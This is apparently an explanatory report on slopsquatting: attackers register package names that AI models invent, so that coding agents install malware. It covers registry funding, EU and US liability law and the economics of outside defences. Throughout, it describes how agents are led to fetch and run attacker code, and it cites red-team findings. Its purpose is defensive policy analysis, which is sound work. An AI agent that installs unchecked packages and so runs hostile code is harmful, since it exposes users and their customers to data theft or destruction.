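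Students, hobbyists and volunteers are in a similar position because no employer buys them a package scanner or a network filter. Some also run small, more error-prone models on their own computers.

People who pay nothing still get some of the benefit, because a quarantine on PyPI protects everyone. Many of the trusted observers whose reports trigger a quarantine probably work for security companies. If so, those companies' customers pay for part of everyone's protection. The public benefits less from discoveries that a company keeps for its own products. For example, Socket can warn its customers about a malicious npm package immediately, while everyone else has to wait for npm to remove it.

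### Ways to raise the money

The signatories of the 2025 letter suggested three sources of income: partnerships in which companies pay in proportion to their use, faster or more reliable service for heavy users who pay, and extras such as usage statistics. The OpenJS Foundation says a working group of registries has been developing funding models and shared policies since May 2026. In September, companies including GitHub, Google, IBM and Microsoft signed a pledge calling for more support from the businesses that rely on registries.

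**Usage fees** would match the cost of AI traffic, because companies whose agents download more would pay more. PyPI has promised that ordinary publishing and installing will stay free, but it is considering limits on the heaviest users. The main objection is that downloads are a poor measure of staff work. One malicious package with ten downloads can take more time than a million downloads of a safe one. Fees would also raise almost nothing from model errors, since a failed install downloads nothing. And the company running the agent would pay even when another company had trained the model.

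Paid tiers are easier to introduce, and PyPI already has some. It charges companies for organisation accounts and offers service agreements with larger size limits and priority support. But only one employee handles support requests, so giving paying customers priority could make volunteers wait longer. The agreements could also create more work than their fees cover. According to the June minutes, the agreements as written seem to commit the foundation to supporting anything related to PyPI.

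**Contributions tied to failure counts** would come closest to charging developers for their own models' errors. A registry could count attempts to install the package names each model invents and bill its developer. But the registry couldn't tell which model was responsible for a name that several invent, and anyone could run up a competitor's bill by repeatedly requesting names the competitor's model invents. Developers would also have a reason to stop giving registries the lists of invented names that registries need to block those names.

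An independent tester could avoid some of these problems by putting the same questions to every model, as Churilov did for about $1,160. The result would still depend on the measure. Suppose the five models in that test had equal use and their developers shared an annual bill of $750,000. OpenAI would owe about $169,000 for GPT-5.4-mini if the bill were split by the share of package names each model invented, but about $121,000 if it were split by the share of answers with an invented name. The second figure is lower because the model often refused to answer.

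Collecting the money would be even harder for open models such as DeepSeek's, because neither the developer nor a registry knows how much people use the downloaded copies. Registries also can't make a developer pay.

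## Who is legally liable when an exploited model error causes harm

The criminal who plants malware under an invented name is liable for the damage, but victims can rarely identify that person, let alone collect money, so they have to seek compensation from the companies whose products led them to the malware. New European Union rules will let private individuals, but not companies, claim from the maker of an agent, and often from the model's developer, without proving carelessness. In the United States, a claim against either company depends on questions courts have not settled. Package registries face little legal risk in either place.

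### One case and five possible defendants

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program, and the model behind the agent invents a package name that a criminal has already registered on PyPI. The agent installs the package, and its code destroys the files on the machine.

| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Liable | Liable |
| Application maker | Liable to private individuals if the agent is defective | Possibly liable for negligence |
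| Developer | The same, if the model made the agent defective | Possibly liable for negligence |
| User | Usually the victim | Usually the victim |
| Registry | Probably not liable unless it knew about the malware | Probably not liable |

The user can also be sued. If the destroyed files held customers' records, those customers may be able to claim compensation from the user for failing to protect the records adequately, and the user would then want to recover the money from someone else.

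### What EU law counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* requires member states to make manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, however careful the manufacturers were. It applies to products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product doesn't mention software. A heavily modified later version might count as a new product and fall under the new directive.

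The new directive lists software as a product. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), which Lexaris reproduces, adds that this includes software customers can only access online, and that providers of AI systems are manufacturers. But it also says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product.

That exclusion gives a developer its best defence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained bad health advice. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A developer could argue that a wrong package name in a chat window is also just bad advice. The argument is much weaker for an agent that installs the package itself, because the software has then acted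 on the user's machine.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it and what other products they will use with it. For a coding agent, those include registries where strangers can publish. A product isn't defective solely because a better one exists, so a competitor's lower error rate wouldn't be enough to prove a defect.

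The predictability of these errors helps the victim. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove here, because Lanyado described the problem in 2023. A developer might also argue that its model became dangerous only when the criminal registered the name. This defence would work better for an open model that people have already downloaded, because a manufacturer that can still update its software is responsible for failing to provide safety updates.

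Victims may need the developer's records to show that the model produced the name. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The developer can then try to rebut that presumption.

### Who pays, and for which losses

The application maker is the manufacturer of the agent, and the model is a component of it, even if the agent reaches the model over the internet. If the model made the agent defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the application maker or the model developer, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the agent's design. For example, Cursor's agent gave the right repository address far more often when it searched the web first, so a developer could blame an application maker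 whose agent doesn't search.

Neither company can reduce what it owes by blaming the criminal, because Article 13 of the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment, which might matter if the user had approved the installation after a clear warning.

The main limits concern who can claim and for what. Only human beings can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

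- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work

A hobbyist who loses family photographs therefore has a claim, but a company whose build server (the machine that assembles its software) loses the same amount of data does not, because a company isn't a human being and the data are for work. The directive covers a freelancer's laptop if it is also used privately, but not the client files on it.

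The list also poorly covers the harm these attackers usually cause. Malicious packages typically copy passwords and access keys without destroying or corrupting anything. A hobbyist who lost savings through a stolen password might have no claim under the directive, though national law could provide one.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software if its maker develops and supplies it outside any commercial activity. The aim, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, is to avoid hampering innovation and research. A volunteer who publishes a small model is therefore exempt. A company that gives a model away may still be covered, because a free product can be part of a business. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Whether the directive covers an open model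 such as DeepSeek's could depend on how the company earns money from it.

Package registries are harder to classify. A distributor can become liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a victim's request. A victim might argue that npm, which belongs to a commercial company, distributes the criminal's package and can't name anyone behind it. The argument looks weaker against PyPI, a free service run by a nonprofit.

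A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, protects companies from liability for illegal content they store for others if they don't know about it, or if they act quickly once they do. A registry that receives a detailed malware report and doesn't act quickly could therefore lose this protection, so PyPI's backlog of reports could become a legal problem too.

Companies that the directive excludes have to sue under national law, usually by proving fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, including for businesses, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing such rules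 back.

### Negligence and other people's crimes in the United States

American victims would most likely sue for negligence, which is mainly a matter of state law. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

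$$B < P \times L$$

For instance, if the names a developer's model invents had a 10% chance each year of leading to a $100,000 loss, any precaution that prevented the loss for less than $10,000 a year would be worth taking. Finding the names costs little, as Churilov showed. Stopping the model from giving them without making it worse at coding could cost far more, and nobody has good figures for the probability $P$ or the loss $L$.

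The developer would also argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the loss. Older American cases often accepted this kind of argument. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway spilled gasoline and a man lit a match near it. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway was not liable if he had started the fire on purpose.

Courts now usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable when an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes there and had let security decline.

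By that standard, slopsquatting is foreseeable. Researchers have published warnings since 2023, and some have written to developers. When OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ruled Spira and colleagues' report out of scope, they may have created evidence that they knew of the risk to repositories and skills.

Even if the harm was foreseeable, the developer may not be liable. The landlord in *Kline* had a close relationship with the tenant, whereas a developer may have none with a customer whose records were on the user's machine. Many states also don't allow compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and courts disagree about whether lost data count as damaged property. Some states let a jury assign part of the blame to a criminal who isn't part of the lawsuit, which can reduce what the developer pays. The EU directive doesn't allow this reduction.

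### Section 230 and invented answers

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A malicious package on PyPI comes from the criminal who uploaded it, so a victim would have difficulty suing the registry for carrying it. A warning can end a service's protection in the EU, but it doesn't necessarily do so under Section 230. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court protected AOL even though it had received complaints about a false post and, according to the plaintiff, was slow to remove it.

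Section 230 also protects services that block harmful material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a software company's lawsuit against the maker of a security program that had blocked the company's products. The maker of a link filter therefore has some protection both when the filter misses a phishing site and when it blocks a legitimate one. However, the same court later refused to protect a company accused of blocking a competitor to gain an advantage.

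It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects a model's output. A developer can argue that the model only rearranges text that other people wrote, but the law doesn't protect anyone who helped create the information. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, although the court decided that case on other grounds.

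A developer's claim to Section 230 protection is particularly weak when the model invented the name, because nobody else provided it. The claim is stronger when a model repeats a wrong name from someone's README, or when a search tool passes on a live phishing link, as Perplexity did with one imitating Wells Fargo. In the PyPI case, the victim could also sue over the installation instead of the answer. Installing software isn't publishing, so Section 230 may not apply to an agent's actions.

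### What courts have decided so far

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is a rare decision on a developer's liability for a false answer. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

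A victim of malware would have clearer evidence of damage than Walters did. Warnings should also count for less when an agent installs the package, since it does the same harm whether or not anyone believed the model's answer. But the judge gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, and an AI developer accused of negligence over package names could present similar evidence.

Businesses that use chatbots to serve customers can less easily blame the model for its errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. American courts don't have to follow this small Canadian decision, but its reasoning could support a claim against an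 application maker.

American product liability law could also apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of a chatbot app proceed as product claims, but excluded claims about the ideas in its conversations. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. This distinction is nearly the same as the EU's distinction between software and information, and a claim about an agent that installs packages without checking them would seem to be about design.

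### What the small print can do

Developers use their terms of service to try to limit what customers can claim. In its consumer terms of December 2024, for example, OpenAI offered the service without warranties, told users to check the answers and capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much data was lost. Licences for open models often include similar disclaimers.

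American courts often enforce contract terms that limit liability, though the limits on those terms vary by state, especially for serious carelessness. The terms generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the user's customers. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the new Product Liability Directive.

A contract can also require an application maker to reimburse the developer if someone sues, so a small application maker could end up paying for a model error that it had no power to correct. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a template state law that would void contracts that pass a leading developer's liability to other businesses. A second template from the group would also ban liability waivers and forced arbitration.

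### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

Three members of Congress released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

It isn't obvious that this rule would cover the PyPI case. The user chose to use the agent, so the clearest third party is a customer whose records were on the machine. The agent installed a package on a computer it had permission to use, and the criminal's code then caused the harm. A court would have to decide whether installing the package was an action against the customer. The bill also concerns the most advanced models, so a small model that invents far more package names might not be covered. States could go further, since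 the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as a floor for state law.

Other drafts address the problem more directly. The CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. This would help victims who otherwise struggle to show that a duty exists. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, but Leake & Andersson write in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that it is unclear whether the administration would support it.

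Some campaigners want strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The concern about open models applies to exploited errors because a developer would remain responsible for downloaded copies that it could not monitor or correct.

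### Where liability should fall

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the "cheapest cost avoider" should bear the cost of an accident. In a later paper, he and Jon Hirschoff described this party as the one best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

When models invent package names, a registry can block a known name for every model's users with less effort than developers would need to correct their models one by one. But each developer is better placed to find out which names its model invents, and it can weigh the effort of a correction against other improvements.

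In 1972, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested that when it isn't clear who can avoid a harm most cheaply, the law should put the cost on whoever can most easily pay someone else to prevent it. That favours making developers liable. A handful of large developers could pay two registries to block the names their models invent, whereas a registry would find it much harder to collect money from millions of programmers.

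Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) starts from a different problem, how to stop wrongdoers whom the law can't deter directly. A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent an offence by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. Kraakman set out four conditions for making gatekeepers liable:

| Condition | Registry | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties don't deter the wrongdoers | Met, since attackers are hard to identify | Met, for the same reason |
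| The gatekeeper lacks enough reason to act on its own | Partly met, since PyPI already blocks many names but earns nothing by it | Partly met, since errors annoy customers but others bear most of the harm |
| It can stop the offence even if the wrongdoer looks for a way around it | Met for names on its own index | Not met, since other models give many of the same names |
| The law can get it to detect offences at a reasonable cost | Met if it has a list of names, doubtful otherwise | Partly met, since finding names is cheap but correcting a model may not be |

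A registry fits this theory well because `pip install` normally fetches packages from PyPI, so an attacker whom PyPI turns away can't use the name elsewhere. Domain registrars fit less well, since a buyer refused by one can try another. A model developer is hardly a gatekeeper, because the attacker needs only the model's answers to ordinary questions.

The two theories therefore differ on who should be liable when a registry does its job badly and a developer does nothing. Kraakman's conditions point to the registry, even though it did nothing to create the risk. Calabresi's approach can put the cost on the developer because it can reduce the number of people its model misleads or pay the registry to act, even though it cannot control what the attacker registers.

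Calabresi's approach seems the better guide to who should pay for the harm. If PyPI had to compensate victims for every malicious package it missed, its safest response would be to stop letting strangers publish, which would shut out honest volunteers. Kraakman's theory supports a narrower duty to block a package name promptly once someone has shown the registry that models invent it. The registry would need a way to receive those reports, and Churilov couldn't find one at npm.

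## Whether outside defences weaken developers' incentive to fix models

Outside defences can lead a developer to do less about its model's errors, but only if the developer was paying for enough of the harm to have a reason to fix them. Developers probably pay for very little of it at present, so registries that block names invented by models are unlikely to reduce developers' efforts much. That could change if courts or legislators make developers pay for more of the harm.

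### The argument in numbers

The moral-hazard argument against outside defences is that they give developers less reason to fix their models. A developer fixes errors partly to avoid consequences such as paying compensation or losing customers. If PyPI blocks a package name that the developer's model keeps inventing, fewer people install malware, so the developer faces fewer of those consequences.

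A small calculation shows when it matters. Let $x$ be the developer's yearly effort to reduce errors and $c(x)$ the cost of that effort. $H(x)$ is the harm the remaining errors would cause if no third party blocked anything, $q$ is the fraction of that harm that gets past outside defences, and $s$ is the developer's cost share. The developer picks $x$ to minimise its total cost:

$$c(x) + s\,q\,H(x)$$

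Suppose that $c(x) = x$ and $H(x) = 20e^{-x}$, both in millions of dollars. The errors would then cause $20 million of harm if the developer did nothing, and each extra million spent on effort would remove about 63% of whatever harm was left. The developer stops when another dollar of effort would save it less than a dollar:

$$x = \ln(20\,s\,q), \text{ or } 0 \text{ if } 20\,s\,q \le 1$$

The table compares having no outside defence ($q = 1$) with having one that stops 80% of the harm ($q = 0.2$).

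| Cost share | Outside defence | Effort ($ million) | Harm that gets through ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 2.30 | 2 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.69 | 2 |
| 20% | No | 1.39 | 5 |
| 20% | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| 5% | No | 0 | 20 |
| 5% | Yes | 0 | 4 |

If the developer bears 50% of the cost of harm, the defence doesn't help victims, because the developer cuts its effort by just enough to cancel the benefit. The developer saves $1.61 million a year, while the registry pays for the blocking. If the developer bears only 5%, it has so little incentive to fix the model that it makes no effort even without the defence, so the defence prevents $16 million of harm.

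The defence also raises the cost share at which the developer starts spending on repairs, from 5% to 25%. If new court decisions raised a developer's share from 5% to 20%, the developer would still spend nothing with the defence in place, whereas it would start to spend $1.39 million a year without it. Moral hazard could therefore become a problem later even if it isn't one now.

A defence can also make repairs cheaper. If a registry tells the developer which invented names people try to install, the developer can fix those first. Suppose such reports halve the cost of effort, so $c(x) = x/2$. With a cost share of 50% and the defence in place, effort rises to 1.39 and harm falls from $2 million to $1 million.

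### How much depends on the curve

The exact cancellation at 50% results from the curve chosen for $H$. Other curves produce different outcomes, even with the same cost share and defence.

| How effort reduces harm | $H(x)$ | Harm without the defence | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra million removes the same proportion | $20e^{-x}$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Each extra million removes a smaller proportion | $20/(1+x)$ | 6.3 | 2.8 |
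| $4 million removes the errors completely | $20(1-x/4)^2$ | 0.8 | 4.0 |

In the last row the defence makes things worse. Without it, the developer would have paid for a nearly complete repair, but instead it makes no repair and relies on a defence that lets a fifth of the harm through.

The last curve probably doesn't describe invented names in general, since nobody has found a way to stop a leading model from inventing them. It might describe a short list of known names, such as the 104 that all five models in Churilov's test invent, because a developer could filter those out of its model's answers quite cheaply. A developer that bore half the harm might not build that filter if it knew that registries had blocked the whole list.

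With a cost share of 5%, the developer does nothing under all three curves, with or without the defence, and the defence cuts the harm from $20 million to $4 million. The developer's cost share therefore matters more to this question than the shape of the curve.

Nobody has measured that share. It is probably small, because American courts haven't settled whether developers are liable, the new EU rules exclude claims by companies, and developers' donations to registries don't depend on their models' error rates. But developers also have a reason to fix wrong answers that annoy customers, and some defences preserve it. If PyPI prohibits a name, the installation fails and the customer can see that the model was wrong. If a code host redirects a wrong address to the right project, the customer may never notice the error, so redirects, though more convenient, remove more of the developer's incentive.

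### What developers have done so far

Leading models invented package names about as often in 2026 as the best models did in 2024. This could mean that developers made little effort or that the problem is hard. Churilov suggests that developers may have gained nearly all they can from cleaning up package names in their training data, and that different companies' later training has become more alike. Churilov's study doesn't test either explanation, and neither involves outside defences. The studies that measure invented names don't isolate the effect of blocking on developers' effort.

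Suggestions of package names that once hosted malware are a better sign of low effort by developers, because difficulty doesn't explain them as easily. Models still suggested at least 23 such names, all listed in public records. A developer that runs its model as a service could look up each name before showing the answer. But an application maker could do the same, and Churilov tested the models without the checks that an application might add.

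It is less clear that developers left these names alone because registries had dealt with them. npm had put placeholders under its names, while PyPI had only removed the packages. If developers were relying on npm's placeholders, we would expect them to have been more careful about the PyPI names. Models output both kinds, which looks more like inattention. But Churilov could count only the names that models still output, so we can't tell from the figures whether developers had already removed more of the PyPI names.

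A proper test would compare names that registries block with similar names that they don't, and see which new models stop producing first. npm allows a rough version of this test, because nobody outside the Ember project can register a name in its `@ember` scope. The five models gave the four `@ember` names on the shared list about 37 times each, and the other 12 npm names about five times each. Developers may have neglected the safe names, but more likely the models repeat them because `@ember` names appear so often in real Ember code. PyPI keeps its list of prohibited names secret, so developers couldn't single out its blocked names for neglect.

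Developers' efforts to prevent invented packages are more evident in coding tools than in the models themselves. In a test of 100 web-development tasks, the security company Trend Micro found that agents that reason before answering invented fewer packages and that checking names against live registries worked best, though neither method eliminated the problem. Trend Micro also says that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, tests its code and drops libraries that fail to load. The researchers connected the registry checks to Cursor themselves, so that result is better evidence of what is possible than of what Cursor's maker had done.

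Codex's tests catch a package that doesn't exist but may miss one that an attacker has registered. They therefore help more with programs that don't run, which customers notice, than with mistakes an attacker can exploit. A developer that bears only a small share of the losses from its model's failures would be expected to have these priorities, but anyone who wants working code would also start with errors that stop it from running.

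Companies' responses to reports are also hard to interpret. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* says that most of the model developers notified of its findings ruled them outside their reward programmes. The developers based these refusals on the programmes' rules, not on anyone else's defences, and a developer that won't pay for a report may still act on it. GitHub and OpenClaw also placed the responsibility elsewhere, but companies can do that whether or not an outside defence exists.

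There is even less evidence about package names and web addresses, because neither Churilov nor Unit 42 describes sending the results to the developers. The developers may never have received a report, so they can't be blamed for ignoring one.

### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Software makers have faced a similar question for decades. A researcher who publishes a security flaw warns customers and embarrasses the maker, but also tells attackers where to look.

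*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly software makers patched public flaws and flaws that were still private. It uses records from SecurityFocus and from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. At any given moment, a maker that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT hadn't published. A second public dataset gave consistent results.

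The researchers didn't choose at random which flaws became public, so the result depends on how well they adjusted for other differences. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed their 2001–2003 data and found that, before any adjustment, public flaws took longer to fix. The blog's explanation is that people tended to report the most severe flaws privately, and makers fixed those first.

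Shape of Code concludes that, after adjusting for severity and other factors, patches took about 35% longer when a flaw stayed private. The delay was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. A later version of the analysis put the average delay at 63%, and neither version fits the data well.

The re-analysis also seems to contain a mistake. In its type of statistical model, a positive coefficient means an earlier patch, and severe flaws and open-source makers both have positive coefficients, as expected. But the variable that the blog describes as marking private reports also has a positive coefficient, which would mean that private reports led to faster patches. Either the description of the variable or the conclusion must be wrong. The estimates of 35% and 63% are therefore unreliable, although the unadjusted comparison is still a good reason for caution about the original result.

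If publicity does speed up patches, it might also make AI developers work harder to stop their models inventing names. But the comparison is limited because a software flaw usually has one owner who can release a patch, whereas several developers' models can invent the same name and none of the developers has a simple patch. The study also examined publicity rather than third parties blocking attacks, so it supports telling people about errors more than it supports leaving errors unblocked.

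In a 2004 argument described in *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012), Eric Rescorla accepted that disclosing flaws makes software companies work harder, but doubted that their products would improve enough to make up for the easier attacks. Rahul Telang replied that without disclosure, companies wouldn't release patches at all. Andy Ozment later studied bug reports and found that software did become more secure with age, which supports the case for disclosure. Invented names may be safer to publish than software flaws. Churilov's accidental leak had no detectable effect on registrations, though the study could have detected only a large effect.

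### Banks and disputed withdrawals

Cash machines offer a closer comparison, because countries differed on who paid for the same kind of failure. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove the customer was committing fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible.

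The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, reports that American banks spent less on security than banks in three other countries but suffered much less fraud. The banks in those countries grew careless, and acted only when epidemics of fraud forced them to. The economist Hal Varian suggested to Anderson that this was moral hazard. In a later paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Tyler Moore say only that the British problem "may have been" moral hazard, with staff growing lazy because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

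In Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, British banks used special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson concludes that the British banks really bought the hardware as evidence against customers' claims, though it was supposed to make the system safer. An AI developer could likewise spend money on warnings and test results that would look good in court without making its model's answers much safer. Making developers pay a larger share of the cost of failures would therefore encourage them to fix their models only if they couldn't use such evidence to avoid paying.

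The American rule also didn't cause the flood of false claims that British bankers predicted. Customers who lied about withdrawals cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants developers to compensate victims, though banks record each withdrawal and a developer may have no record of what someone installed.

The evidence in Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* is limited. It comes from interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements from victims, and a search of published work. Anderson did much of this research in 1992 as an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. The paper isn't a controlled comparison, and the countries' banks differed in other ways that could have affected fraud.

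In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals. As the lawsuit went on, the official figure rose to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high, and Anderson guessed that it was nearer one in 10,000. Branch staff sent complaining customers away and nobody kept central records of the complaints, so the banks couldn't see patterns in the fraud. AI developers are in a similar position if nobody tells them which invented package names people try to install.

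The comparison supports the part of the calculation about cost shares. British banks took less care when customers paid for the failures, just as the developer in the calculation makes no effort when its cost share is 5%. The comparison is much weaker evidence about outside defences, because no third party was blocking fraudulent withdrawals for the banks. Banks could also repair their own systems, but a developer willing to pay for a repair may not know how to make one.

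### Do blocks teach users bad habits?

Moral hazard can affect users as well as developers. The SquatGuard project reserved package names beginning with `mcp-`. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a critic told its organiser that the project was "enabling" newcomers' bad habits. The critic thought the responsible way to welcome new users was to teach them not to run untrusted code or assume that PyPI is safe.

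The organiser replied that large companies are spending millions of dollars to persuade people with little technical skill to take these risks. Many of those people are encountering PyPI for the first time. The organiser wanted to both protect and educate them, and pointed to the Python community's habit of improving its default settings so newcomers can learn safely.

The calculation above supports the critic's point. Users bear most of the harm now, so their care can fall further than developers' can. A user with a cost share of 100% and the same costs would cut their effort from 3.00 to 1.39 when a defence appeared, and the harm would stay at $1 million.

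But a protection makes people relax only if they know about it. Someone who has never heard of slopsquatting isn't checking package names, and wouldn't start if PyPI stopped blocking risky ones. Experienced programmers are more likely to know what registries do, but they can also see that the protection has gaps. The argument about habits is weakest for agents, which may install a package without the user seeing its name.

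The critic's objection is stronger against SquatGuard's placeholders, which install normally, than against PyPI's own blocks, which show the user an error.

One participant suggested a tool that would check an agent's packages against lists of approved and forbidden names, with exceptions for packages the user had reviewed. This would give newcomers a safe default without occupying names on PyPI. But the people who most need the tool are the least likely to install it, so the makers of coding agents would have to include it.

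### Why registries should block names anyway

Even if outside defences make developers somewhat lazier about fixing their models, registries would still have good reasons to block invented names, because a diligent developer can't eliminate every source of them.

When a developer fixes a model that invents names, the fix doesn't reach old copies of open models, other companies' models that invent the same names, or files that already contain those names. Blocking the names protects people in all these cases.

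A widespread defence may also discourage attackers altogether. TaoSecurity reproduces Anderson and Moore's summary of research on Lojack, a car theft prevention system. Once enough car owners in a city had installed it, thefts fell sharply because trading in stolen cars had become too dangerous. Owners without Lojack benefited too. If registries blocked enough invented names, attackers might stop querying models for them. The effect would probably be weaker, since an attacker loses nothing when a registry blocks a name, while a car thief risks arrest.

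Removing a defence would be a poor way to put pressure on developers. With a cost share of 5%, it would expose people to another $16 million of harm without getting any extra effort from the developer. With a cost share of 50%, the developer would respond, but users would be at risk until the repair was ready. It makes more sense to keep the defence and find another way to give developers an incentive to fix errors.

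### Designs that keep the pressure on

Four designs try to preserve developers' incentive to fix their models: publishing how many errors third parties block, charging developers for those errors, letting blocks expire, and setting conditions for distributing a model or agent. The table shows the original calculation under each design, with a cost share of 5% and a defence that stops 80% of the harm.

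| Measure | Developer's effort ($ million) | Harm that gets through ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence alone | 0 | 4.0 |
| Publicity doubles the cost share to 10% | 0 | 4.0 |
| The block expires | 0 | 20.0 |
| A store requires $1 million of effort | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| The developer pays for all the harm that the defence blocks | 2.79 | 0.2 |

These results assume that each measure works as intended, which is a generous assumption for the last one.

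A registry could count the attempts it blocks to install package names that a model invented, and publish the total for each model. Customers could consider the total when choosing a model, and engineers at the developer could use it to argue for more resources. Arora and colleagues found that software makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT hadn't published. If that result applies here, publicity might also speed up repairs. The result also suggests that a well-known organisation should do the counting.

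Raw counts would be misleading, because a popular model causes more failed installs than an obscure one with a higher error rate. It would be fairer to publish each model's error rate on a fresh set of questions, along with how many it refused, and to use the registry's counts only to show which kinds of error matter most. The registry should publish only totals and send the names to developers privately.

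Publicity may still be too weak to change much. In the calculation, doubling the developer's share of the cost to 10% has no effect, because the developer makes no effort until its share passes 25%. Publicity could do more if it also cost the developer money. Anderson observes in *Security Economics* that laws on data breaches had this effect. A company that loses the records of 5 million customers has to write to all of them, which costs enough to interest its insurers. A similar law could require a developer to notify users if its model gave them a name that turned out to hold malware. This would also help the victims, though the developer would have to keep and search people's conversations to find them.

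In theory, charging developers for the failures that a defence blocks can fully restore their incentive to fix models. The developer with a 50% cost share cut its effort from 2.30 to 0.69 when the defence appeared. If it also had to pay for 50% of the harm that the defence blocked, it would face the same costs as without the defence and return to an effort of 2.30. The harm that gets through would fall from $2 million to $0.4 million, and the charge would raise $0.8 million, which could pay for the blocking.

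The idea has precedents in computer security. Varian noticed that people who would spend $100 on software to protect their own computers wouldn't spend $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon. He proposed charging the network operators whose customers' computers send the attack traffic, since operators can put pressure on their users or supply the software themselves. In 2000, Jean Camp suggested tradable permits for insecure systems, modelled on pollution permits. Under such a scheme, a developer that could reduce its errors cheaply would sell permits to one that couldn't.

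Both ideas depend on measuring each company's contribution, which is harder for invented names than for network traffic. A network operator can see which customer sends the traffic, but a request for a missing package doesn't show which model suggested the name. The amount of harm prevented is also unknown. Few invented names are registered within six months, so most blocks stop nothing in that time, and a flat fee per block would have little to do with the harm prevented.

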